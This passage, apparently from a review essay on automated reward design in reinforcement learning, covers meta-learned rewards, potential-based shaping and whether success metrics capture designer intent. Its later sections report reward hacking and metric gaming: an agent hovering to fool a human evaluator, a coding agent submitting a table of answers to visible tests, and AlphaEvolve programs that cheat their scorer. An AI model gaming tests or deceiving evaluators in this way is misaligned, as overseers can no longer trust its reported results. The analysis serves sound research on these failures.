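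Population-based training makes a greedy choice only when it compares agents, while LIRPG makes one after every policy step. But LIRPG can later reverse a bad change to the reward, whereas population-based training may have already overwritten the agents needed to undo one.

Wang and colleagues turned their version of the formula into a method. Their reward is a weighted sum of events, like the points in capture the flag, and the outer loop chooses weights that align the two policy gradients. They report faster learning and better results than other methods on small grid worlds and simulated robots. They also argue that if the two gradients match, the two rewards lead to the same policy. That holds only if the gradients continue to match as the policy changes, and comparing them at the current policy can't ensure this. In the key example, their method would penalise fetching for the same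 reason LIRPG does.

### Looking further ahead

The obvious remedy is to differentiate through more updates, but the memory or computation needed grows quickly because the computer has to store or recompute every intermediate policy and then work backwards through them all. A lifetime in the key-and-boxes world could contain around 31,000 policy updates, and Zheng and colleagues cut the calculation off after five.

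To make up for part of what this loses, they trained a lifetime value function, a network that estimates how much task reward the agent will still collect before its life ends. The outer loop then scores the agent by

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV

where r₁ to rₙ are the task rewards over the next n steps and V is the estimate for everything after them. In Random ABC, V can rise after the first visit to A, because an agent that knows A's value can expect to earn more from then on. The outer loop can therefore credit the reward that led the agent there, even if A turned out to be worth −0.8.

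When Zheng and colleagues replaced the lifetime return with the return of one episode, results got worse on Random ABC, on its version with swapping values, and in the world with the key. All three require the agent to accept a bad episode to do better in later ones. This is fairly direct evidence of short-horizon bias in a learned reward, and it also shows that a value function can reduce that bias.

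This only partly solves the problem, because the value function extends the period over which the outer loop counts task reward but not the number of updates it differentiates through. If a reward works by changing how the policy learns over hundreds of updates, the outer loop still misses most of that effect. The value function can also be wrong, especially early in training, and the outer loop then follows a wrong estimate of long-term reward instead of an accurate measure of short-term reward. The experiments did not vary the limit of five updates, so they don't show how much differentiating through more updates would have helped.

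Their method avoids one of LIRPG's other biases by testing each updated policy on the next stretch of experience, rather than on the data that produced the update.

### Training the reward without differentiating

Another approach avoids differentiating through the learner. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) treat the reward function as a second agent. Its action at each step is the reward it gives the first agent, and its return is the task reward the first agent collects over its lifetime. They train the second agent with PPO, treating the first agent's learning as part of an unpredictable environment.

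In their experiments, each policy learned from only 4,000 steps of experience, collected in two batches. PPO made 64 passes over each batch, split into 16 minibatches, for a total of 1,024 gradient steps per batch. Differentiating through more than 2,000 such steps would take a lot of computation, but the black-box method needs only the agent's score after training. It would work just as well with a learner that used the reward in a non-differentiable way.

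The main drawback of the black-box method is noise, because it estimates how each reward changed the policy from many lifetimes in which much else also varied. A meta-gradient traces this effect through the policy's updates. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore expect meta-gradients to give a less noisy signal, but they did not compare the two methods directly.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. For each task, they trained the reward function on 50 variations, with the target or the object in different places, and then tested it on 50 new ones. New agents trained with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained on the dense reward experts had written for the task. Agents rewarded only for success made little or no progress in the 4,000 steps. The success rate with the learned reward was as high on the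 new variations as on the old ones.

The comparison leaves out the training of the reward function, which took place on many similar tasks before the new agents began learning. The outer loop also used the experts' dense reward as its task metric, although the learned reward function received only the success signal. The method therefore still needed someone to write a good dense reward for the training tasks, but not for each new variation the robot met.

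Transfer was much weaker between different kinds of task. In a larger test, the reward function was trained on ten kinds, such as opening a window and sweeping a puck off a table, and then tested on five others. Agents using the learned reward still improved on the new kinds, but they succeeded considerably less often than on the original ten.

Pappalardo and colleagues also tried learning the advantage function instead of the reward. The advantage function estimates how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. The learning algorithm normally calculates this from the rewards that follow, so a network that outputs it directly replaces part of the algorithm. Learning the advantage function worked slightly better than learning the reward, but the difference was statistically significant only for pressing a button and for the ten training tasks in the larger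 test.

### Learning the whole update rule

If the outer loop can replace the advantage calculation, it can in principle replace everything else in the learner. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) learned a complete update rule, which determined both what an agent predicts and how it learns from its predictions. It trained the rule only on toy environments, yet agents that used the rule made real progress on Atari games.

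A larger version followed in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for that paper, describe how they discovered a rule called DiscoRL:

1. Many agents learn at once, each in its own environment. All of them use the same "meta-network" to update their policies and predictions.
2. Each agent makes some predictions with no assigned meaning. The meta-network can turn them into anything that proves useful for learning.
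3. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform, computes a meta-gradient, and adjusts the meta-network.
4. At the end, the meta-network is fixed, and new agents use it to learn in new environments.

The first version, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. For Disco103, the researchers added two suites of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including some not used to discover it, and that it improved with more varied and complex training environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) uses Disco103 to study a harder setting, in which an agent's teammate is also learning, so each agent's updates change the problem the other faces.

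DiscoRL searches for a better learner L and uses the environment's own reward r unchanged, whereas LIRPG searches for a better r and leaves L unchanged. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes DiscoRL's update rule as a teacher that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for its action probabilities and predictions.

This difference affects what each method can transfer. A learned reward encodes facts about particular tasks, such as that the key comes before the box, so it helps new kinds of agents on similar tasks. An update rule gets its information about the task from the reward it is given, so it can work on an unfamiliar game with different scoring, though it still depends on the environments it was trained in. *GREMLIN* tests whether 16 randomly generated neural environments can replace the human-designed games in that training, and leaves open whether longer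 training would make the resulting rule competitive.

It is also unclear which kind of search is best for discovering such rules. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note a severe lack of comparisons between the approaches.

A designer who worries about fidelity can check a learned reward more easily than a learned update rule, because a reward assigns a number to behaviour. The designer can feed it a sequence of actions and see whether the agent would gain from them. Zheng and colleagues used this method to find that their reward began to discourage the agent from choosing the better object shortly before each swap. An update rule doesn't provide such a number, so Oh and colleagues had to analyse DiscoRL's unlabelled predictions to learn what they stood for. They found that some anticipated large rewards and others anticipated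 how random the policy was about to become.

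## The case for restricting the search to rewards that keep the best policy

An unrestricted search can select a reward whose best policy is bad at the task, as long as the agent trained on it scores well. A stricter approach would rule out such rewards before the search begins. The agent would always receive the task's own reward, and the outer loop could choose only among additions that provably leave the best policies unchanged. This rule would exclude both the evolved point values in capture the flag and LIRPG's learned bonuses.

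### Potential-based shaping

The theory comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It starts with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding F to the task reward does not change which policies are best, whatever Φ is. A badly chosen Φ can slow learning, but it cannot make a worse policy the best one.

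The proof adds up F over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel. If the run never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero. If it ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, since otherwise the agent could gain by choosing where to stop. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the agent starts, so the return of every policy shifts by the same amount. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) points out that near-best policies therefore stay near-best too.

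Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### A loop that pays and a loop that doesn't

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider with a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The rider went round in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

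An invented task with two places, Far and Near, shows how a bonus can change the best policy. The agent starts at Far. From Near, it can finish the task for a reward of 10 or go back to Far. The discount factor γ is 0.9. To encourage progress, an engineer adds a bonus of 4.5 for every move from Far to Near. Going straight to the finish then earns 4.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.5, while going back and forth forever earns 4.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) ≈ 23.7.

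If the potential is 0 at Far, 5 at Near and 0 after the finish, moving from Far to Near still earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The agent then gets −5 for leaving Near, whether it goes back or finishes. Because this penalty comes one step later, its discounted value is 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, so a round trip from Far earns a total of 0.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With the ordinary bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
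|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 9 | 13.5 | 9 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 23.7 | 0 |

If the agent started at Near, both behaviours would earn 5 less than under the task reward alone, and finishing would still be better by 10.

Reward code written by a language model usually has no guarantee of keeping the best policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its own generated rewards lack this guarantee, and warns that a bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile for the agent to prolong an episode.

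### What a good potential can do

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for learners such as Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as setting different initial value estimates. An agent that starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s makes the same updates as one that starts at zero and receives F. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state. The result does not automatically extend to neural networks.

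The ideal potential for each state is the highest return that any policy can achieve from it. With this potential, the best action in any state earns 0 on average and every other action earns less, so an agent that looked only at its next reward would act perfectly. Restricting the search to potentials therefore still allows some rewards that help a short-sighted agent. In the invented corridor with food at one end, a potential of minus the distance to the food would lead even a one-step planner straight there. The 30-step planner would also avoid the detour that the bonus for new squares caused.

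Such a potential is hard to find. Someone who knows the highest achievable return from every state has already solved the task, and the corridor potential requires knowing where the food is, whereas a bonus for new squares requires neither.

### Searching over potentials

An outer loop can search for the potential. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008) evolved potential functions together with the learner's settings, including its learning rate, its discount factor and how randomly it chose actions. They tested this on mountain car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley, and on foraging by the Cyber Rodent, a wheeled robot that recharges by latching onto battery packs.

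In the doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, Elfwing (2007) reports that the best solution for mountain car improved performance early in learning more than tenfold, and that learning settled on a robust policy more than 60 times faster. For foraging, the potential and settings were evolved in simulation, and a real robot using them learned about as well as the simulated one.

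Evolution soon made the agents almost stop trying random actions, and it favoured a low value for the setting that controls how far back the learner spreads credit for a reward. Both changes make sense if the shaping rewards from the potential guide the agents accurately at every step. The factors of 10 and 60 measure the combined effect of the potential and the settings, so shaping alone may have contributed much less. The guarantee also covers only changes to the reward. The search could change the discount factor, which can affect which policy is best.

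The potential can change while the agent learns. The shaping reward at step t is then γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), and the intermediate terms still cancel in the sum because each step subtracts the number that the previous step added. Müller and Kudenko use this result to improve a potential throughout training with guidance from a vision-language model.

Practical training systems can break the conditions of the proof. Many learners reuse old experience, so rewards computed from different versions of the potential can mix in the same update. *TACO* (2026) trains language models to use tools and rewards a model for the rise in a potential between two points in its work. The potential is an estimate of how promising the model's position is, and the training method rescales the rewards within groups of attempts. The paper therefore presents the theorem as support for its design and doesn't claim a full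 guarantee.

### Converting other bonuses

Many useful bonuses, such as rewards for novelty, aren't differences in a potential. Researchers have looked for ways to convert them automatically, so that an outer loop could propose any bonus and train the agent on the converted version. A method from 2015 turned out to preserve only the first action of the best policy. A later one, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), fades the bonus to zero before training ends.

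In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) give the agent each bonus as usual, then subtract it from the agent's reward either at the end of the episode or after a fixed number of steps. They enlarge the amount subtracted to make up for discounting. This leaves the best policies unchanged, provided that no bonus depends on actions the agent has yet to take.

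They tested this in a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus for a square shrank with each visit in the same episode, but an agent could still earn more by dawdling than by going straight to the goal. With the larger of two bonuses tested at γ = 0.995, the results were:

| Reward | Training steps to converge | Average episode length afterwards |
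|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | did not converge | – |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Bonus repaid at the end | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Bonus repaid after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Bonus repaid after 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The agent with the plain bonus learned to reach the goal but took more than 20 unnecessary steps. Taking the bonuses back promptly removed nearly all of these extra steps and sped up learning. When the bonuses were taken back at the end, the agent still took long routes. The best policy was the same, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. All three versions also subtracted the average bonus from each bonus. Without that adjustment, the agent whose bonuses were taken back at the end never learned to reach the goal.

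The same methods failed on a much harder task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent must complete long sequences of moves before it scores. The plain bonus rewarded unfamiliar screens. Agents whose bonus was cancelled by a deduction at the end of the episode never scored a point. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a deduction of about 23,000, and penalties of this kind ruined learning. Cancelling the bonus after one step worked better but still did significantly worse than the plain bonus. PIES did well at first, then declined as its bonus faded and never recovered.

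Forbes and colleagues propose a looser correction called ADOPS. It keeps separate estimates of the task reward and the bonus that will follow each action. If the bonus would make an action that is worse for the task look good, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to prevent this. If the bonus would make a better action look bad, ADOPS raises it just enough. The corrected reward can preserve the best policies without being potential-based. This doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, because ADOPS uses information about the particular environment.

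A version that phased the correction in during training scored significantly higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038). This is the best evidence so far that guaranteeing the best policy is kept need not lower performance in a game this hard. But the correction starts at zero, so the agent explores early on with an almost unrestricted bonus. The proof also assumes accurate value estimates, and a neural network's are only approximate.

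### Learning how far to trust a bonus

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, take a middle course. A person supplies a shaping reward f, which may be good or bad, and the outer loop learns a weight z for it in each situation:

training reward = task reward + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

The policy trains on the sum, while the weights change only to increase the task reward. Two of the three versions calculate this change with a meta-gradient.

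The main test was cart-pole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. With a helpful f, which gave 0.1 for pushing in the right direction, the meta-gradient versions raised the average weight from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8. Hu and colleagues then reversed f, so that it penalised the agent for correcting the pole. Agents that added this penalty to the task reward did badly throughout training, as did agents using the conversion method from 2015. The meta-gradient versions learned negative weights, which turned the penalty into a reward, and kept the pole up for around 180 steps. New agents that started with the learned weights did better than agents trained without shaping.

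A reward that is wrong everywhere is easy to repair by reversing its sign. In both tests, the agent learned faster with a single weight for all situations than with the full method. The full method did better when f was helpful on one side and harmful on the other. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) objects that the approach needs a useful shaping reward to begin with, but the reversed reward shows that an informative one is enough.

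This middle course is closer to free search than it looks, because z can take any value in any situation, so z × f can equal any bonus wherever f isn't zero. The outer loop can therefore also cancel a term that the designer wanted. On simulated robots, Hu and colleagues used an f that rewarded gentle joint movements, a term earlier researchers had introduced as a safety constraint. For the hopper and the walker, the learned weights led to more forceful movements and a higher task reward. Hu and colleagues counted this as a success because only the task reward mattered in their experiment, but a designer who had added the term to protect the robot would see it as a loss of fidelity.

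### What the guarantee leaves out

Supporters of free search reply that a bounded agent may never reach the best policy, so preserving it can be worth little. Bahrpeyma notes that much more is known in theory about which rewards preserve the best policy than about which ones make it easier to learn. The forgetful bird has to keep exploring, but a potential based on position would tend to draw it to one square and keep it there.

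*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics used direct shaping rewards, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Before that study, researchers had tested potential-based shaping, which has this guarantee, mostly in grid worlds and other simple systems.

The theorem also assumes that the task reward is correct. If the delivery robot earns 1 per parcel, no potential can make the careful robot C better than the faster robot B. The search also can't add a penalty for hitting patients if that would change the best policy. The designer has to put the penalty in the task reward, which has the advantage of making every such wish explicit. Capture the flag has a subtler mismatch, because only the inner loop discounts a win. Shaping would preserve the best policy for the discounted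 reward, which may not be the policy that wins most often.

The two experiments on converted bonuses gave opposite results, and neither involved a search for the reward. AutoRL and Eureka did search for rewards, but neither ran a comparable search over potentials. A fair test would compare a search over potentials with a search over unrestricted rewards, using the same learner and budget for both. Both searches would include the task reward alone as a candidate, and the winners would be retrained on new seeds.

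Such a test should also vary how long the final agents train. If the bounded-agent argument is right, the unrestricted rewards should do better when training is short, and their lead should shrink as the agents approach the best policy. If they then fall behind, the search has found rewards that speed up early progress but lead to a worse final policy, and a designer who can train agents for longer should keep the guarantee. A lead that lasted on several hard tasks, even with the longest training the designer could run, would justify giving up the guarantee, provided that people who watched the agents found no new exploits.

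## Does the metric say what the designer wants?

Free search and potential-based shaping both assume that the designer's measure of success is correct. The third view is that it may not be. A task metric is usually a few lines of code that stand in for a goal, and a few lines don't capture everything the designer cares about. A designer who writes one reward by hand trains one agent and usually watches what it does, but an outer loop compares hundreds of agents by score alone, so it has hundreds of chances to find one that scores well because of something the metric leaves out.

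### Broken goods

Suppose that some of the delivery robot's parcels contain glass, and that one candidate reward in 50 trains a robot that breaks the glass. (This figure is invented, like the earlier ones.) The metric, deliveries per hour, counts a parcel even if its contents are broken. The chance that the outer loop selects a robot that breaks glass therefore depends on whether breaking it saves time.

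If the robot breaks glass by gripping parcels too tightly, it saves no time, because a tight grip takes as long as a gentle one. The grip therefore has no effect on the score, and the winning reward is as likely as any other candidate (2%) to produce a robot that grips too tightly, however many rewards the search tries.

Now suppose that the robot breaks glass by dropping parcels at the door instead of lowering them, which saves 20 seconds. Robot B spends about 257 seconds on each delivery, so dropping would raise its score from 14 to about 15 deliveries per hour. If one dropped parcel in five breaks, only about 12 arrive intact, compared with 14 before. Suppose no careful robot in the search reaches 15. The outer loop then selects a dropper whenever it has tried at least one, and with N candidates the probability of that is 1 − 0.98ᴺ:

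| Candidates tried | Chance that the winner breaks goods, if this saves no time | Chance that the winner breaks goods, if this saves time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 87% |
| 300 | 2% | 99.8% |

If some careful robots scored as well as the droppers, the last column would rise more slowly. A metric can also protect something it doesn't measure. If the robot had to stop and sweep up after every breakage, the search would favour careful robots, just as it already favours robots that avoid bumps.

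Search therefore makes the problem worse only if the bad behaviour that the metric does not measure also raises the score. Even if that behaviour has no effect on the score, search can still do harm when the behaviour is common among the candidates. If most rewards trained robots to grip too tightly, the winning reward would probably do so too, and its score would not show it.

### Two metrics for standing up

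On Humanoid Standup, the choice of metric changed how AutoRL's agents failed. The agent that Faust and colleagues selected for height stayed in a crouch. The agent they selected for the standard return was the only one to stand fully, but it kept falling and getting up again. Neither agent stayed standing, which is presumably what a designer would want.

The agent probably never learned to balance, although the loop looks like an exploit. In the usual version of the task, the standard reward grows with the robot's height at each step, so a robot that stayed on its feet should earn more than one that kept falling.

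The selected weights may explain the crouch. Relative to its height term, the reward selected for height penalised effort 2.3 times as heavily, and impacts four times as heavily, as the reward selected for the standard return. Such penalties could discourage a robot from risking a fall. The height metric ignores impacts, so penalising them heavily did not directly improve a reward's score. The search selected this reward because the agent trained on it reached a greater height than agents trained on the other rewards.

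Even the definition of height could change which agent wins. Suppose the crouching robot's head stays at 0.8 metres, while the looping robot's head spends a third of its time at 1.4 metres and the rest at an average of 0.4. The looping robot wins on peak height, by 1.4 to 0.8, but loses on average height, by 0.73 to 0.8. A metric that counted only seconds spent standing would be closer to what the designer wants, but it would give no partial credit. A designer may therefore have to accept a less faithful metric that a search can use.

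### The thrown package

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from the 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, who measured both whether agents completed a task and whether they did it as instructed. Their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), resembles Eureka but selects rewards by watching the trained agents:

1. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that can read images as well as text, splits a written instruction into subtasks. It then writes several reward functions with a term for each subtask.
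2. RDA trains an agent on each function and records three runs.
3. GPT-5 looks at frames from each run together with the reward values. It gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
4. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 rewrites a subtask if its wording led to unintended behaviour, then revises the reward code.
5. After five rounds, RDA returns the best reward it has found.

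The tests covered 12 tabletop robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four whole-body humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Lee and colleagues reran Eureka with the same model, instructions and training budget, but gave it only numerical statistics. They ran each method with three seeds per task.

For success, they used each benchmark's own yes-or-no check. For alignment with the instruction, they sent five videos of each trained agent to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, which rated every video four times on a scale from 1 to 5. They chose a different model from the one that guided the search to reduce bias. The averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

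| Reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human-written | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Success signal only | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

For the human-written rewards on the humanoid tasks, the paper's text gives 0.08 for success and 0.25 for alignment, but its chart gives the 0.05 and 0.16 shown here. The chart's numbers are probably right, because they match the averages of the individual task results. The description of the alignment scale is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but several tasks score lower.

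On the humanoid tasks, Eureka led on success but trailed on alignment. In one task, the humanoid was instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it, "maintain contact, and push it to the goal location". Eureka's humanoid threw the package to the goal instead, and the success check only required the package to end up close enough.

An early RDA agent also broke the instruction, by leaning its torso against the package. GPT-5 detected that the hands were barely touching it. The revised reward multiplied the term for moving the package forward by the contact score of whichever hand was touching it less, so pushing with the torso earned almost no reward. By the second round, RDA's agents succeeded every time, but their alignment continued to rise, from 0.30 at first to 0.68. A search that selected only for success would not have ranked the later agents any higher.

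The individual results show how much the averages depend on single tasks:

| Humanoid task | RDA success | Eureka success | RDA alignment | Eureka alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Deliver a package | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Open a door and go through | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Basketball layup | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Eureka did not get a higher success rate by throwing the package than RDA did by pushing it. As with the robot with the tight grip, it seems that the metric didn't distinguish the two behaviours and that the rewards Eureka found happened to teach the wrong one. In the object-pushing task, worse behaviour may have brought more success, but 0.80 against 0.67 is weak evidence with three seeds.

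The basketball result is a reason to doubt GPT-4.1's alignment ratings. RDA's agents never scored a basket, and Lee and colleagues say that the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the agents from exploring throws. GPT-4.1 gave them a perfect alignment score, although it was instructed to give the top rating only to videos in which the agent did everything as intended. More than half of RDA's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks comes from this task. Without it, the average alignment scores are 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka. Lee and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-4.1's ratings and human ratings.

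In the study, alignment was at least as high with Eureka's reward as with the human-written one on 15 of the 16 tasks. This is evidence against the third view, which also implies that a search will do more damage than a reward written by hand. Eureka compared well partly because the rating counts completion of the goal, and the human-written rewards often failed to train an agent that could complete it. The exception was lifting a peg upright, where both rewards led to success every time but alignment was 0.96 with the human-written reward and 0.46 with Eureka's.

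### Letting people do the scoring

If a success rate misses so much, the outer loop could use human judgement instead. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) argue that methods like Eureka have a chicken-and-egg problem, because a designer who could write a good metric could just as easily write a good reward. This is too strong as a general claim, since a win in capture the flag is trivial to record but almost useless as a training reward. Their three tasks were running as a humanoid, opening a door with a robotic hand, and driving a car through a simulated neighbourhood. The argument suits the driving task, because most people recognise good driving but few could write a formula for it.

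REvolve has GPT-4 write the reward code and trains 16 agents in each of seven generations. Ten people per generation each watch 20 pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better agent in each pair. They also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs improvement. An Elo formula turns their choices into scores, starting at 1,500 for every agent. GPT-4 then uses the feedback to alter a high-scoring reward or combine two of them. REvolve keeps several separate groups of rewards to prevent one early high scorer from displacing the others.

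Hazra and colleagues also ran REvolve with written metrics and automatic statistics in place of the human judges, and ran Eureka both ways. New evaluators, who had taken no part in the searches, then compared the best agents:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human judges | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve, written metric | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
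| Eureka, human judges | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
| Eureka, written metric | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

By the Elo formula, the evaluators would prefer the agent from REvolve's human-judged search to the one from its written-metric search in 57% to 60% of comparisons, a modest advantage. They also preferred every searched reward, including those selected by a written metric, to the expert-written one.

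More surprisingly, the human-judged searches also scored higher on the written metrics, which they hadn't used for selection. If the written-metric searches had exploited gaps in those metrics, we would expect them to score higher on the metrics and do worse only with the evaluators. But people's comments also gave GPT-4 more information than the automatic statistics did, which may explain the result better than the choice of judge does. Each search also used only two seeds.

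One of these written metrics has a serious gap. Hazra and colleagues used the best driving reward to train new agents in a neighbourhood with more traffic. The agents scored 0.68, close to the human driver's 0.75. But the human drove for all 1,000 steps, while the agents lasted an average of 135 before they crashed or exceeded the speed limit, either of which ends the run. The metric combines several factors, including collisions, speed and distance, and driving well before a crash evidently adds a lot to the score.

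### Are judges harder to exploit?

A person watching an agent can object to behavior nobody anticipated. Someone who sees the delivery robot drop a parcel will mark it down even if no rule mentions dropping. But people can judge only what they see, whether directly or in short clips, so the same person would miss broken glass inside an undamaged box. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent that had to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which convinced the human evaluator that it had succeeded.

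Human judges are also slow and sometimes disagree. Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, argue that human feedback introduces biases and inconsistency, and use language models to give the feedback instead. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) also uses no human feedback. A model that reads images evaluates the agents, and a language model refines the reward in response. The paper reports better results than earlier language-model methods on 14 robot tasks.

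A model that judges thousands of videos can make the same mistake in all of them. One remedy is to use several judges. *R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of critics that vote on segments of behaviour, and tunes the reward with only the high-confidence labels. How much this helps depends on whether the critics make different mistakes. If three critics are each wrong 20% of the time and the system keeps only the labels on which all three agree, about 1.5% of those labels are wrong when the critics' errors are independent, compared with 20% when all three make the same errors. Critics that come from the same language model may well share many errors.

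So far, searches have put far less selection pressure on judges than on written metrics. RDA trained 20 agents per tabletop task and 40 per humanoid task, and REvolve trained 112, while AutoRL trained up to 1,000. The perfect score for basketball shows that a model judge can be badly wrong even in a small search. It does not show whether the search selected for that error, and it is weak evidence of how reliable human judges would be with a thousand candidates.

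### Searches over programs

The clearest examples of a search exploiting its metric come from systems that search for computer programs, not rewards. These systems score each program directly, without training an agent on it, so the examples apply to reward search only by analogy.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and scores each version with an evaluation function that the system cannot change. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They call exploits a frequent failure but don't count them. In one mathematician's experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Another mathematician found that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was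 cheating". An automatic check for known loopholes caught some exploits before the experiments began, but new ones still appeared during the search.

A reward search leaves fewer ways to use tricks like these, because reward code normally affects the score only through the behaviour of the agent trained on it. The delivery robot's reward can't change what counts as a delivery, but it can still train the robot to throw parcels through the door.

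*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines whether longer searches make the problem worse. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and used them to improve their programs. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

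More search did not reliably close the gap, which grew in several settings, especially among the worst cases. In one search for a C compiler, an agent first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table of ready-made answers to the visible tests. The outer loop selected this table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

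As with the dropped parcel, the bad solution had the higher score, so the search only had to find it. But such deliberate exploits were rare. Zhao and colleagues found many more programs whose features worked separately but failed in combination. The hidden tests are also harder than the visible ones, so a weak program can score lower on them without exploiting anything, as the genuine compiler did. A growing gap between visible and hidden scores therefore doesn't always mean more exploitation.

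Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed effects. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database task, but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. A better metric helps if the agent is able to meet it, but may not help if the task is too hard.

### Inspecting and repairing the metric

Supporters of a fixed metric can accept that metrics have gaps and still prefer them to hand-tuned rewards. Faust and colleagues describe the metric as a measure of quality that people can interpret, whereas the reward has to give the agent frequent feedback. A hand-tuned reward has to do both. If an engineer raises the penalty for broken goods, the robot may learn to avoid picking up parcels at all, and the engineer can only find out by training it again.

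Changing a metric can take much less computation. If the outer loop has saved the records of 300 delivery robots, including breakages, the designer can re-rank all 300 by intact deliveries per hour without any new training. The careful robot, with 14 intact deliveries, then ranks above the dropper, with 12. A new search is necessary only if no robot does well enough on the corrected metric.

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve worked similarly. They ran short experiments, inspected the best results, closed the loopholes they found and started again before committing to runs of several days. Some added a second measure as a check, such as the best score with no violations. One mathematician told Bäuerle and colleagues that closing the loopholes takes a lot of effort.

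This approach depends on someone noticing the problem. Nobody will find broken glass in the records if the simulator doesn't model glass. Repairs can also make the metric harder to interpret. A designer might start with deliveries, subtract three points for each broken parcel and 50 for each injured patient, then keep adding terms. The designer is then choosing weights by hand again, and a high total can hide one bad component, as the driving score did in the REvolve experiments. Fixed limits, like the one on contact with other cars in the Gran Turismo experiments, are easier to understand.

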